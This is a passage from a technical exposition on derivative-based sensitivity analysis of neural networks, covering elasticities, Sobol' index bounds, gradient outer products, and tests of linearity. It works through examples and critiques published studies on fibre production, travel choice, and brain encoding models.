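Here the weighted mean is (0.9 × −0.1 + 0.01 × −3)/0.91 = −0.13. The plain mean is about twelve times as large because it gives a person who almost never takes the bus the same weight as a person who nearly always does. The plain mean measures the average traveller's responsiveness, and a company that used it to forecast ticket sales would badly overestimate its losses.

Calculating one elasticity at the average inputs avoids having to choose weights but introduces another error. The two travellers have log-odds of 2.20 and −4.60. If the log-odds are a weighted sum of the inputs, a traveller with average inputs has log-odds of −1.20 and takes the bus with probability 0.23, whereas the two travellers' average probability is 0.455. With a neural network, the average input may also be unlike any real case, such as a person who is 40 per cent employed.

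### Average elasticities in fibre production

Gramsch, Sarishvili and Schmeißer (2020), in *Analysis of the fiber laydown quality in spunbond processes with simulation experiments*, used an average elasticity to rank the inputs of a manufacturing process. The process blows molten polymer filaments onto a conveyor belt, where they form a fabric. The researchers ran 205 simulations with different settings and trained networks to predict the fibre's spread along the belt, its spread across the belt, and the randomness of its pattern. Each hidden unit received only one input, so each prediction was a sum of five separate curves.

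Their measure is the mean of |∂f/∂x| × |x/y|, where y is the output from the simulation instead of the network's prediction. It therefore differs slightly from the size of the network's own elasticity wherever the prediction is wrong.

| Input | Spread along the belt | Spread across the belt | Randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air speed | 0.044 | 0.134 | 0.087 |
| Suction pressure | 0.0 | 0.00001 | 0.019 |
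| Stiffness of the fibre | 0.029 | 0.007 | 0.056 |
| Density | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.022 |
| Mass per unit length | 0.136 | 0.061 | 0.203 |

Gramsch and colleagues conclude that mass per unit length has the largest influence. That holds for two of the three outputs, but air speed has more than twice as much effect on the third, the spread across the belt.

They also found that greater stiffness first increases the spread along the belt and then, at higher values, decreases it. They consider the average elasticity "not applicable" here. That is too strict, because absolute values can't cancel, so 0.029 is still the average size of the response. But it doesn't show the direction, and only their plots of the derivative revealed the reversal. Printing the signed mean beside the absolute one would have warned of this, because the two differ in size only when some of the signs differ.

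### A limit on an input's share of the variance

The mean squared derivative also gives an upper bound on how much of the variation in the output an input can account for. This result comes from global sensitivity analysis, which studies how uncertainty about a model's inputs contributes to uncertainty about its output. Engineers developed this kind of analysis for simulations, but it also applies to trained networks.

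An input's total share, or total Sobol' index, is the fraction of the output's variance that the input accounts for, alone or in combination with others. To estimate it, we draw a random input point, redraw only the input of interest, and record how much the output changes. We repeat this many times and divide half the average squared change by the output's variance. The total shares can add up to more than 1 because a joint effect is included in the share of every input involved.

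Sobol' and Kucherenko (2009), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures and their link with global sensitivity indices*, proved that if the inputs are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, then

total share ≤ ν / (π²V)

where ν is the mean squared derivative and V is the variance of the output. The proof has three steps:

1. Hold the other inputs fixed and subtract from the output its average over the input of interest. The remainder, u, has an average of zero and the same derivative as the output.
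2. Apply a classical result, the Poincaré inequality. A function that averages zero can't move far from zero without being steep somewhere, and on this interval the mean of u² is at most 1/π² times the mean of its squared derivative.
3. Average both sides over the other inputs. The left side becomes the total share times V, and the right side becomes ν/π².

For y = 3x₁ + x₂, the variance is 10/12, and the true shares of x₁ and x₂ are 0.9 and 0.1. The bounds on these shares are 1.09 and 0.12. The bound for x₁ is useless because a share can't exceed 1, but the bound for x₂ shows that x₂ contributes little. For any output that is linear in the input, the bound is 12/π², or about 1.22, times the true share.

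Other distributions need other constants. For a normally distributed input with standard deviation s, the factor 1/π² becomes s², so the bound uses the derivative per standard deviation. Kucherenko and Song (2016), in *Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices*, add a lower bound from the signed mean m. With r as the root mean square,

s²m²/V ≤ total share ≤ s²r²/V

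Kucherenko and Iooss note that the published proof of the lower bound assumes an input with a mean of zero. Subtracting the mean from the input satisfies this assumption without changing the derivatives, so the bound holds for any mean. The gap between the two bounds is s²/V times the variance of the derivative, so it is zero when the derivative is constant. For x² with a standard normal input, the true share is 1, but the bounds are 0 and 2, which rule out no possible share.

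The constants matter when inputs have different scales, as in a flood model from *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures* (Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues, 2012). The model simulated the height of a river relative to a dyke, using eight inputs. The mean squared derivative was 0.0000013 for the river's flow and 0.84 for the height of the bank, yet flow accounted for 35 per cent of the variance and the bank for 4 per cent. The flow was in cubic metres per second and varied by thousands, while the bank's height was in metres and varied by one. Multiplying by the constants correctly identified the four most influential inputs, although the upper bound on flow's share of the variance was 2.8, which is uninformative because a share cannot exceed 1.

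Lamboni and colleagues recommend the bound for screening, which removes inputs with almost no influence. In a test function with twenty inputs, the ten nearly irrelevant ones all had bounds of 0.014 or lower. One influential input had a true share of 0.165 but a bound of 7.98. Lamboni and colleagues estimate that using the bound reduces the number of model runs by a factor of 10 to 100. The backward pass makes this reduction larger for a neural network.

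Ranking the influential inputs by their bounds is riskier. Sobol' and Kucherenko constructed a function of four inputs in which x₁ and x₂ have equal shares of 0.289 but bounds of 0.354 and 0.938. The bound for x₂ is much larger because the function contains (x₂ − ½)⁵, which is almost flat in the middle of the range and very steep at the ends, and squaring the derivatives gives the steep parts more weight. Weighting the squared derivatives according to the input's value can tighten the bound. Kucherenko and Song show that the weight ½x(1 − x) gives the exact share when the output is linear in a uniformly distributed input, and *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) extends weighted bounds to other distributions.

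The theorem requires a continuous output, which excludes predicted labels because their derivative is zero nearly everywhere but their variance is not zero. It also requires independent inputs, which most data sets don't have. Large houses, for instance, have both more rooms and more bedrooms. Averaging squared derivatives over such data still gives a valid description of the network's slopes, but the theorem no longer guarantees the limit on the variance.

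### Directions instead of single inputs

Every summary so far treats the inputs one at a time. Suppose a network compares two travel times and returns ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and x₁ is larger in half of the data. The input gradient is (1, −1) in that half and (0, 0) in the other. Each input has a mean squared derivative of 0.5, so both look equally important, but these values don't show that the network uses only the difference x₁ − x₂.

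The average gradient outer product keeps this information. At each data point, we multiply every pair of entries of the input gradient and put the products in a square table. We then average the tables over the data set. For the travel times, the result is

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| x₂ | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The diagonal holds the mean squared derivatives, and the other entries show whether the derivatives for two inputs tend to have the same sign or opposite signs. Each eigenvector of the table is a direction in the input space, and its eigenvalue is the mean squared derivative along that direction. Here the direction (1, −1) has eigenvalue 1 and (1, 1) has eigenvalue 0, so lengthening one journey while shortening the other changes the output, but lengthening both equally does not. The directions depend on the units of the inputs, so inputs in different units need a common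 scale first.

In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) hypothesise that training makes WᵀW proportional to the average gradient outer product, where W is the matrix of first-layer weights. They propose a similar relation for later layers. In networks trained on four face-classification tasks, the correlation between the two matrices for the first layer was 0.97 or higher. Across 121 tasks with tabular data, the median correlation was above 0.85. They prove the relation only for restricted forms of training, such as training one layer at a time from zero weights.

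The relation doesn't hold for arbitrary weights. In the hand-worked network, whose weights were not trained, the diagonal of WᵀW is (10, 5), so x₁ ranks first. But the mean squared derivatives over the three points (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 1) are 0.5 for x₁ and 5.5 for x₂, so x₂ ranks first.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also tested whether the diagonal identifies the pixels a network depends on. They trained a network to detect lipstick in photographs of faces, with 90.79 per cent accuracy on new pictures. The largest values on the diagonal were around the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person reduced accuracy by only 3.66 per cent, while replacing the eye region reduced it by 27.22 per cent, to slightly better than guessing. This is stronger evidence than the derivatives alone because the researchers changed the pictures and measured the result.

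The table can be computed from gradients alone, so it isn't limited to neural networks. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) describes its use in kernel machines, which predict from the similarity between examples. The method alternates between fitting the model and using the table to adjust how much each direction counts towards similarity.

### Keeping rare high sensitivities visible

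An input may matter greatly in a few cases and hardly at all in the rest. If an input has a derivative of 0.1 at 99 points and 5 at one point, its mean absolute derivative is 0.149 and its root mean square is 0.51. For an input with a derivative of 1 everywhere, both values are 1. Both measures therefore rank the second input higher, and neither shows that the network is five times as sensitive to the first input at one point.

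Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2023), in *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks*, address this with a family of averages:

M_α = (mean of |∂f/∂x|^α)^(1/α)

M_α is the mean absolute value of the derivatives at α = 1 and their root mean square at α = 2. As α grows, the largest derivatives count for more, and M_α approaches the maximum absolute value. A plot of M_α against α is called an α-curve. In the example, the uneven input's curve passes through 1.58 at α = 4 and approaches 5, while the steady input's curve stays at 1. The curves don't depend on the signs of the derivatives, so |x|, which has slopes of −1 and +1, has the same flat curve as x.

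Pizarroso and colleagues' main demonstration uses the formula Y = X₁² + 2X₂ + 0.1∛X₃ with 50,000 random points from standard normal distributions. X₃ looks almost irrelevant by root mean square sensitivity, but its α-curve climbs steeply beyond α = 4 and passes that of X₂, because the cube root is very steep near zero. They conclude that changing X₃ near zero causes large changes in Y.

The arithmetic doesn't support that conclusion. The slope for X₃ exceeds the slope of 2 for X₂ only when X₃ is within about 0.002 of zero, and crossing that region changes Y by about 0.026, compared with a standard deviation of about 2.4. The slope of a cube root is also infinite at zero, which violates the theorem's smoothness condition and makes the maximum depend on which random point falls closest to zero. A high maximum is a reason to inspect the cases that produce it and calculate the effect of a realistic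 change in the input.

They also applied the curves to trained networks. In a network that predicts the progression of diabetes in 442 patients, blood pressure rose from fifth place to second as α increased. They suggest that blood pressure affects the prediction differently for some patients. This is possible, but the maximum at the end of the curve comes from a single patient, so the finding should be checked on new patients. A rising curve also doesn't show whether the slope changes with the input itself or with other inputs.

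### Spread across inputs and spread across trainings

The standard deviation in the first table measures how much the derivative of one fixed network varies between data points. Analysts often use this spread across inputs as a sign of non-linearity. Spread across trainings instead measures how much a derivative, or a summary of derivatives, varies between networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights.

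The spread across inputs can be zero while the spread across trainings is large, or the other way round. In the earlier example of two identical inputs, the functions 2x₁, 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂ all fit the training data perfectly, but their derivatives with respect to x₁ are 2, 0 and 1. Each derivative is constant, so its spread across inputs is zero, but the standard deviation across the three functions is 0.82. If three trainings all produced exactly x², the spread across trainings would be zero, and the spread across inputs at the five points of the first table would be 2.83.

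Pizarroso and colleagues write in *NeuralSens*, citing Beck (2018), that the derivatives will be the same regardless of the training conditions if the network predicts precisely enough. This is not true in general, because the three functions all predict the training data without error but have different derivatives.

Dividing the spread across inputs by the square root of the number of data points measures how much the average derivative would vary with a different sample of cases and the same network. Presenting this figure as the uncertainty of the average derivative is a common mistake, because it leaves out variation between trained networks. For each of the three functions the figure is zero, even though their average derivatives are 2, 0 and 1. To measure the spread across trainings, an analyst has to train several networks, summarise each over the same data, and compare the summaries.

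Putting the derivatives from all the networks into one histogram mixes variation between cases with disagreement between networks. If every network contributes the same number of points, the variance of the combined values is the average variance within the networks plus the variance of their means. Reporting these two parts separately shows which one makes a histogram wide.

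## Telling linear from non-linear dependence

Wong and Farooq write that the Jacobian "allows discrimination of linear and non-linear dependence" in their travel model, and they seem to be referring to its spread across inputs. They give no procedure, and add only that they calculated a Jacobian for each trip and estimated the density of the elasticities. Their remark rests on a theorem about constant derivatives, which firmly supports a finding of non-linearity but gives much weaker support to a finding of linearity.

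### A function is linear exactly when its Jacobian is constant

A differentiable function on a connected region is linear if and only if its Jacobian is the same at every point. A region is connected if a path inside it can join any two of its points. We only need to prove the theorem for one output, since each row of the Jacobian belongs to a different output.

If f(x) = c + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ, the derivative with respect to xᵢ is bᵢ everywhere, so the input gradient is constant. The other direction takes three steps:

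1. Suppose the input gradient is (b₁, …, bₙ) at every point, and let g(x) = f(x) − (b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ). The gradient of g is then zero everywhere.
2. Take two points joined by a straight line inside the region. Along this line, g is a function of one variable with a derivative of zero, so it has the same value at both ends.
3. In a connected region, a chain of straight lines can join any two points. So g equals some constant c everywhere, and f(x) = c + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ.

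The conclusion still holds for a ReLU network, even though it has no derivative at its switching points. Its output is continuous, so g can't jump there.

The region must be connected, but real data often fall into separate groups. For example, the small network f(x) = x + 5 ReLU(x − 1) − 5 ReLU(x − 2) has slope 1 below x = 1, 6 between 1 and 2, and 1 above 2. If every data point lies below 1 or above 2, all the derivatives are 1. Yet the output is x in the lower group and x + 5 in the upper one, because the slope is 6 in the gap between them.

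### From the theorem to a test

If a network's Jacobians at two data points differ by more than rounding error, the network is certainly not linear, but this test doesn't measure how far it is from linear. For example, the derivative of f(x) = x + 0.001 sin(1000x) is 1 + cos(1000x), which varies between 0 and 2 with a standard deviation of about 0.71, but the function is never more than 0.001 from the line y = x.

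If the Jacobian is the same at every data point, the network may well be linear over the data, but a finite number of points can't prove it. Suppose an input takes only whole numbers, such as the number of children in a household, and the function is x + sin(2πx)/(2π). The derivative is 2 at every whole number, but the outputs there are 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, which lie on a line with a slope of 1. An analyst who looked only at derivatives would correctly conclude that the data follow a line but would report a slope of 2 instead of 1.

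A simple check for linearity also uses the outputs. In a linear network, the gradient multiplied by the difference between two data points equals the difference between their outputs. For the whole-number function, the predicted rise from each number to the next is 2, but the actual rise is 1. For the network with the gap, the predicted rise between x = 0 and x = 3 is 3, but the actual rise is 8.

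ReLU networks allow a stronger conclusion because they are made of linear pieces. Within a piece, each hidden unit stays on or stays off, and the conditions for this are linear inequalities in the inputs. If two points satisfy these inequalities, so does every point on the straight line between them. So if the same units are on at every data point, the network is exactly linear over the data and everywhere between them. In the hand-worked network, both hidden units are on at (2, 1) and (3, 1), where the outputs are 2.5 and 2. The output at the midpoint, (2.5, 1), is therefore their average, 2.25.

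Comparing gradients only between a data point and its immediate neighbours also makes any ReLU network look linear, because points very close together almost always share a flat piece. Second derivatives miss the non-linearity too, since they are zero wherever they exist. The comparison therefore has to cover the range of interest. In the hand-worked network, the gradient is (−0.5, 2.5) at both (2, 1) and (3, 1), but (1, 2) at (1, 1), where the second hidden unit is off.

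### Linear in what?

A model can be linear in one output and non-linear in another. Take a logit model in which the log-odds of choosing the bus are 2 − 0.05x, where x is the travel time in minutes:

| Travel time | Log-odds | Derivative of log-odds | Probability | Derivative of probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | −0.05 | 0.73 | −0.0098 |
| 40 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.50 | −0.0125 |
| 100 | −3 | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.0023 |

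The model's log-odds pass the linearity test, but its probability fails. Softmax and its two-class version, the sigmoid, always make the response non-linear because a probability has to stay between 0 and 1.

This matters for Wong and Farooq, who differentiate probabilities. They note that their model reduces to a standard logit model if its hidden units have no connections to the data. Even that reduced model's Jacobian would vary from trip to trip if distance had different coefficients for different modes, so a varying Jacobian can't show that the hidden units have added anything non-linear.

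A better choice is the logarithm of the ratio of two modes' probabilities, which equals the difference between their scores. The derivatives of this log ratio are constant in a logit model with linear utilities. In Wong and Farooq's model, each hidden unit adds a term ln(1 + eᵃ) to a mode's utility, where a is a weighted sum of the data. The slope of this term changes with a, so variation in the log ratio's derivatives would come from the hidden units, not the softmax.

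Whether a dependence is linear also depends on how the input is expressed. If a model is linear in the sine and cosine of the time of day, which Wong and Farooq use as inputs, its output follows a smooth wave over 24 hours and is therefore non-linear in clock time. Likewise, a network with a constant derivative with respect to the logarithm of price has a curved response to price itself. A finding of linearity is therefore incomplete without both the output and the form of the inputs.

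### The spread of elasticities is the wrong test

Elasticities are constant for functions of the form cxᵏ, and most straight lines don't have that form. A test that equated constant elasticity with linearity would wrongly accept y = x², whose elasticity is 2 everywhere, and wrongly reject y = 2 + 3x, whose elasticity rises from 0.6 at x = 1 to 0.94 at x = 10.

In the bus example, the log-odds are exactly linear, but the elasticity of the probability changes from −0.27 at 20 minutes to −4.8 at 100 minutes.

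Wong and Farooq report only elasticities. The elasticity with respect to distance has a mean of −0.635 and a standard deviation of 0.535 for driving, and a mean of −0.084 and a standard deviation of 0.336 for walking. Utilities that are linear in distance could produce these spreads, because the elasticity of a choice probability depends on the distance and the probabilities, which both differ between trips. Wong and Farooq treat the variation mainly as a sign of differences between travellers. To test for linearity, they would have needed the spread of the derivatives of the log ratios.

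### Rules based on the mean and the spread

*Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments* (Morris, 1991) proposed a rule of this kind for computer simulations, long before analysts applied it to neural networks. The method starts from a random input point, raises one input by a fixed step Δ, and divides the change in the output by Δ. The result, called an elementary effect, is a slope measured over a finite step. Repeating the calculation from other starting points gives a set of elementary effects for each input. The number of simulation runs grows only in proportion to the number of inputs (*A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, 2025), so the method suits models with many inputs.

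*Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015) sets out what the elementary effects of an input can look like:

- They are zero everywhere, so the input has a negligible influence.
- They have the same non-zero value everywhere, so the effect is linear and additive.
- They change with the input's own value, so the effect is non-linear.
- They change with the value of another input, so the two inputs interact.

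A large standard deviation of an input's effects can come from curvature or interaction, and the usual summaries don't distinguish between them. *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014) therefore puts both in one group. It applies this grouping to a flood model with two outputs, overflow and cost. For overflow, the standard deviation of each input's effects was much smaller than their mean absolute value, and the review concludes that overflow depends linearly on the inputs. For cost, the two were of similar size for the influential inputs, which points to non-linear effects, interactions or both.

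Elementary effects use a finite step, so ripples that are small compared with the step barely affect them. For x + 0.001 sin(1000x) and a step of 0.5, every elementary effect lies between 0.996 and 1.004, so Morris's rule classes the function as linear, whereas the derivatives suggested it was non-linear. A finite step can also hide real non-linearity, because a wave whose period equals the step has elementary effects of zero.

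Pizarroso and colleagues give the corresponding rule for exact derivatives in *NeuralSens*. If the mean and the standard deviation of an input's derivatives are both near zero, the output is unrelated to the input. If only the standard deviation is near zero, the relation is linear. If the standard deviation is not near zero, the relation is non-linear, whatever the mean.

They demonstrate the rule on artificial data from the formula Y = X₁² − 0.5X₂ + 0.1ε, where ε is random noise. The three inputs follow standard normal distributions, and the formula doesn't use X₃. A network with ten hidden units, trained on these data, gave the following results:

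| Input | Derivative in the formula | Mean derivative of the network | Standard deviation | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 2X₁ | −0.005 | 1.945 | Non-linear |
| X₂ | −0.5 | −0.486 | 0.067 | Linear |
| X₃ | 0 | −0.003 | 0.030 | No effect |

All three conclusions are correct, but they were easy to reach because the largest standard deviation is about 29 times the next largest. Pizarroso and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say in general how small a standard deviation must be to count as near zero, and they were working on a statistical test for this.

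Dividing the standard deviation by the size of the mean doesn't work as a test for non-linearity. The ratio is 0.14 for X₂ but about 9 for X₃, so an irrelevant input would look strongly non-linear. A fixed threshold, such as 0.1, doesn't work either, because its meaning would change with the units of the input or the output.

In another example, they trained a network on real data to predict Madrid's daily electricity demand from the temperature and a measure of how closely each day resembled a working day. A plot of the derivatives against temperature shows negative values on cold days and positive ones on hot days, which fits the use of heating in winter and air conditioning in summer. The rule would show only that the relation is non-linear, but the plot also shows where the response changes direction.

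### How much of the output is linear

The share of the output's variance that a linear function can reproduce is more useful than a label of "linear" or "non-linear". If the inputs are independent and standard normal, the mean and spread of the derivatives set a limit on this share.

The first step is Stein's lemma, which connects the average derivative with linear regression. The density φ of the standard normal distribution has the derivative φ′(x) = −xφ(x). Integration by parts therefore gives, for any function that doesn't grow too fast,

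E[f′(x)] = ∫ f′(x)φ(x) dx = ∫ x f(x)φ(x) dx = E[x f(x)]

where E stands for the average over the distribution. With several inputs, the same argument works for each one while the others stay fixed, so E[∂f/∂xᵢ] = E[xᵢ f].

Now fit a linear regression to the network's own outputs. For independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, the least-squares coefficient of xᵢ is E[xᵢ f]. By Stein's lemma, this is the average sensitivity mᵢ. The variance that the best linear fit explains is therefore

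L = m₁² + m₂² + …

or, in other words, the squared length of the mean gradient.

To deal with the rest of the variance, we can write the function as a sum of Hermite polynomials. For one input, the first four are 1, x, x² − 1 and x³ − 3x. For several inputs, the building blocks are products of these, such as x₁x₂, which has a total degree of 2. Two different building blocks are uncorrelated under the normal distribution, so their variances add up. If Vₖ is the variance from all the terms of total degree k, then

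variance of f = V₁ + V₂ + V₃ + …

Differentiating a Hermite polynomial of degree k gives k times the one of degree k − 1. The mean squared derivative of each term, added up over all the inputs, is then k times the variance of that term. For example, x² − 1 has a variance of 2 and a mean squared derivative of 4. So

mean squared gradient = V₁ + 2V₂ + 3V₃ + …

The terms of degree 1 are the best linear fit, so V₁ = L. Their derivatives are constant, and the derivatives of all the higher terms average zero. If we subtract the squared mean gradient, what remains is the total variance of the gradient, S, which is the sum of the squared standard deviations of all the inputs' derivatives:

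S = 2V₂ + 3V₃ + … ≥ 2(V₂ + V₃ + …) = 2R

where R is the variance that the linear fit leaves unexplained. The variance of the gradient is thus at least twice the non-linear variance, and exactly twice if the function has no terms above degree 2.

*Gaussian Phase Transitions and Conic Intrinsic Volumes* (2014) proves an inequality of this kind that improves on the Poincaré inequality from the previous section. Under the Poincaré inequality, the variance of f for standard normal inputs is at most the mean squared gradient, and *Normal Convergence Using Malliavin Calculus With Applications and Examples* (2017) shows that the two are equal only when f is linear.

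An analyst can compute a guaranteed minimum for the linear share, L/(L + S/2), from the means and standard deviations. In the *NeuralSens* example, L is 0.236 and S is 3.789, so at least 11.1 per cent of the variance of the network's output is linear. The noise-free formula that generated the data has a linear variance of 0.25 out of a total of 2.25, which is also 11.1 per cent. The two figures match closely because the formula has no terms above degree 2 and the network learned it well.

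The result can also be used to judge whether a standard deviation is small enough to ignore. The squared standard deviations for X₂ and X₃ add up to about 0.005, so together they add at most about 0.003 to the limit on the non-linear variance, compared with an output variance of about 2.

A small S guarantees that a function is nearly linear, but a large S does not guarantee that it is strongly non-linear. For example, S is 0.5 for x + 0.001 sin(1000x), so the inequality allows a non-linear variance of up to 0.25, but the actual variance is about 0.0000005.

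Second derivatives can narrow this gap when the function is smooth. *Central limit theorems for conic intrinsic volumes and Wiener chaos analysis* (2026) shows that the mean squared gradient is at most the variance plus a correction based on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. *Variance Bounds* (2024) expands the variance of a function of one normal variable in terms of the function's successive derivatives. For x², where x is standard normal, the mean squared first and second derivatives are both 4. Subtracting half the second from the first gives the variance, 2.

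The second derivatives that software returns for a ReLU network miss the bends at the switching points, so neither approach works with them. For example, a single ReLU with a standard normal input has a mean squared derivative of 0.5 and a variance of 0.341. Software returns a second derivative of zero for this ReLU, so the expansion would wrongly give a variance of 0.5.

The limit based on first derivatives does hold for ReLUs. For the single ReLU, the derivative is 0 for half of the data and 1 for the other half, so L and S are both 0.25, and at least 67 per cent of the variance is linear. The exact share is 73 per cent, so a straight line reproduces most of the variation despite the change in slope.

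### An example with three inputs

Take f = 2a + b² + ac, where a, b and c are independent standard normal inputs.

| Input | Derivative | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 + c | 2 | 1 |
| b | 2b | 0 | 2 |
| c | a | 0 | 1 |

The mean gradient is (2, 0, 0), so L = 4 and the best linear fit is 1 + 2a. The terms 2a, b² and ac are uncorrelated and have variances of 4, 2 and 1, for a total of 7. A linear function can therefore reproduce 4/7 of the variance, or 57 per cent. The remaining variance is 3. The variance of the gradient is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, exactly twice the remaining variance, because f has no terms above degree 2.

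The *NeuralSens* rule classes all three inputs as non-linear. It classes a as non-linear because the slope of f in a depends on c, even though f is a straight line in a for any fixed b and c. The rule also does not show that more than half of the output's variance is linear.

The linear fit leaves out b and c because their average sensitivities are zero, even though removing either one from the function would change its outputs.

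### The nonlinearity coefficient

Philipp and Carbonell (2018), in *The Nonlinearity Coefficient*, combine the same quantities into one number for a whole network:

NLC = √( E[tr(J Cₓ Jᵀ)] / tr(C_f) )

Here J is the Jacobian, Cₓ and C_f are the covariance matrices of the inputs and outputs, and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For one output and independent inputs with a variance of 1, the coefficient is the square root of the ratio of the mean squared gradient to the output variance. A linear function has a coefficient of 1.

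In the three-input example, the mean squared gradient is 4 + 6 = 10, so the coefficient is √(10/7), or about 1.20. The Hermite expansion explains the number. For independent standard normal inputs,

NLC² = (V₁ + 2V₂ + 3V₃ + …) / (V₁ + V₂ + V₃ + …)

which is the average degree of the terms, weighted by their variance. In the example, 4/7 of the variance has degree 1 and 3/7 has degree 2, and the average is 10/7. It also follows that the non-linear share of the variance is at most NLC² − 1. A network with a coefficient of 1.1 is at least 79 per cent linear by this measure.

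Philipp and Carbonell checked the coefficient against a more direct measure of non-linearity, made by moving away from a data point until the output predicted from the gradient was wrong by more than a set tolerance. They sampled 750 fully connected network designs, 250 for each of three data sets. In the untrained networks, the typical value of the direct measure closely matched the coefficient.

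They then trained each network with 40 different learning rates. The networks that made the fewest errors on new data had started with a coefficient between about 1 and 3. Networks with coefficients far outside this range generally predicted new data poorly, though some with very high coefficients fitted their training data almost perfectly. Training lowered the coefficient in the great majority of networks.

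Non-linearity compounds with depth. A single ReLU has a coefficient of 1.21. Philipp and Carbonell also measured untrained networks with 48 layers of activations and a normalisation step in every layer. For six of the eight activation functions they tried, including ReLU, the network's coefficient was close to the single-unit coefficient raised to the 48th power, which is nearly 10,000 for ReLU. The output of a deep untrained network can therefore change direction over tiny input distances, even though a single ReLU is 73 per cent linear.

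### Inputs that don't follow a normal distribution

The derivation used the normal distribution twice, in Stein's lemma and in the Hermite polynomials. Correlation between inputs matters little if they are jointly normal, because the mean gradient still equals the regression coefficients and the other formulas require only the covariance matrix, which the nonlinearity coefficient already includes. Non-normal inputs do cause errors.

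When the dependence is non-linear, the average sensitivity may not match the slope of the best linear fit. For x³ with x spread evenly between 0 and 1, the mean derivative is 1, but the regression slope is 0.9.

The coefficient can also fall below 1, the value for a straight line. For cos(πx) on the same interval, it is 0.91, so by this measure a cosine is more linear than a line. If the input is always −1 or +1 and the function is 1.5x − 0.5x³, the coefficient is zero because the derivative is zero at both values, even though the output changes from −1 to +1. *The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021), a longer work on the same measure, proves that the coefficient is at least 1 for normal inputs, with equality only for linear functions, and that it can drop to zero for other inputs.

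Real inputs are often far from normally distributed. The moments that Wong and Farooq report for trip distance imply a skewness of about 2.6, whereas a normal distribution has a skewness of zero. Their binary variables for places and purposes are even further from normal.

For such data, the analyst can skip the derivatives and fit an ordinary linear regression to the network's outputs. The proportion of variance that the regression explains is the linear share over those data, whatever their distribution. This share is 57 per cent for the three-input example, and 100 per cent for the input that is always −1 or +1, since two points always lie on a line. The regression describes the network rather than the outside world because it is fitted to the network's outputs, not to measured outcomes. A strong non-linear response in a handful of cases adds little to the variance, so the regression can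 miss it. The individual derivatives help find such cases.

### Non-linearity in models of brain responses

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian-Based Interpretation of Nonlinear Neural Encoding Model*, used the variation of Jacobians to compare areas of the brain. Their data came from four people who looked at thousands of photographs in a brain scanner. They converted each photograph into 768 numbers with CLIP, an existing image network, then trained a smaller ReLU network to predict the response in each voxel, a small block of brain tissue, from these numbers. They used 8,000 photographs for training, 1,000 for deciding when to stop training, and 1,000 for testing.

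Their measure, which they call Jacobian-based Nonlinearity Evaluation (JNE), has three steps:

1. Average the Jacobians over the 1,000 test photographs.
2. For each photograph and voxel, add up the absolute differences between the 768 derivatives and their averages. This gives the distance of that photograph's gradient from the mean gradient.
3. For each voxel, take the standard deviation of these distances over the photographs.

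A linear network has a JNE of zero because all the distances are zero, but a non-linear network can also have a JNE of zero. For example, if half of the data is on each side of zero, the derivatives of |x| are −1 and +1, their mean is 0, and every distance is 1. The standard deviation of the distances is then zero, and so is the JNE, although the function bends sharply in the middle of the data. The same happens for a single ReLU with evenly split data. The average distance, which Gao and colleagues calculate as an intermediate step, avoids this problem because it is zero only when all the Jacobians are the same.

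Their first simulation doesn't reveal the problem. They calculated the JNE of single activation functions in a narrow window that slid along the input, and reported a peak for ReLU at zero. When about half of the window is on each side of the bend, the formula gives a value close to zero. But they had rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1, so even a very small value could appear as a peak of height 1.

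A second simulation used untrained networks with 768 random inputs and activation functions inserted at different depths. The JNE was 0 without activation functions, about 0.12 with one in the earlier position, 0.14 with one in the later position, and 0.16 with both. This shows that the measure responds to non-linearity in networks with many inputs, where the distances do vary. The values hardly differed between four activation functions, or between inputs ranging up to 100 and up to 10,000. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because with inputs this large the smooth functions tested behave almost exactly like ReLU.

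In the brain data, JNE was lowest in the primary visual cortex, which receives visual signals first. It was higher in the intermediate visual areas and highest in areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. The pattern was broadly the same in all four people, but in one person JNE was not clearly higher in the intermediate areas than in the primary cortex, and in another it was lower in a face area than in the early visual areas.

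Part of this pattern could come from the size of the predicted responses. Multiplying a network's output by 10 also multiplies its JNE by 10. Gao and colleagues standardised the measured responses, but a network's predictions vary more for voxels that it predicts well, so those voxels will tend to have a higher JNE. The researchers recognise that JNE mixes the strength of a response with its non-linearity. They recalculated it in four versions, two of which rescaled the derivatives, and the maps correlated at 0.92 or above with one another. This is fair evidence that scale doesn't explain the whole pattern. But all four versions use the standard deviation of distances, so comparing them can't reveal the problem with |x|. Dividing by the variance of the predictions, as the nonlinearity coefficient does, would have corrected for scale directly.

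The non-linearity may belong only to the network and not to the brain. Gao and colleagues trained a second network without the ReLUs, which made it linear, and it predicted the responses about as well. In the first participant, the accuracy of the two networks across voxels had a correlation of at least 0.82 in every visual area. Gao and colleagues conclude that comparing accuracy is a poor way to measure non-linearity. But if the non-linear part of a network doesn't improve its predictions, the data don't confirm that this part describes the brain, and it may be a by-product of training.

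"Linear" here means linear in CLIP's 768 numbers, which are themselves a highly non-linear function of the photograph. A voxel with a JNE of zero can therefore respond to the photograph in a very non-linear way, and the low values in the primary visual cortex don't show that this area processes images linearly. CLIP's own Jacobian also changes from photograph to photograph, and its effect on a voxel depends on which of the 768 numbers that voxel uses. CLIP can therefore affect comparisons between voxels, although Gao and colleagues argue that it can't because all the voxels share it.

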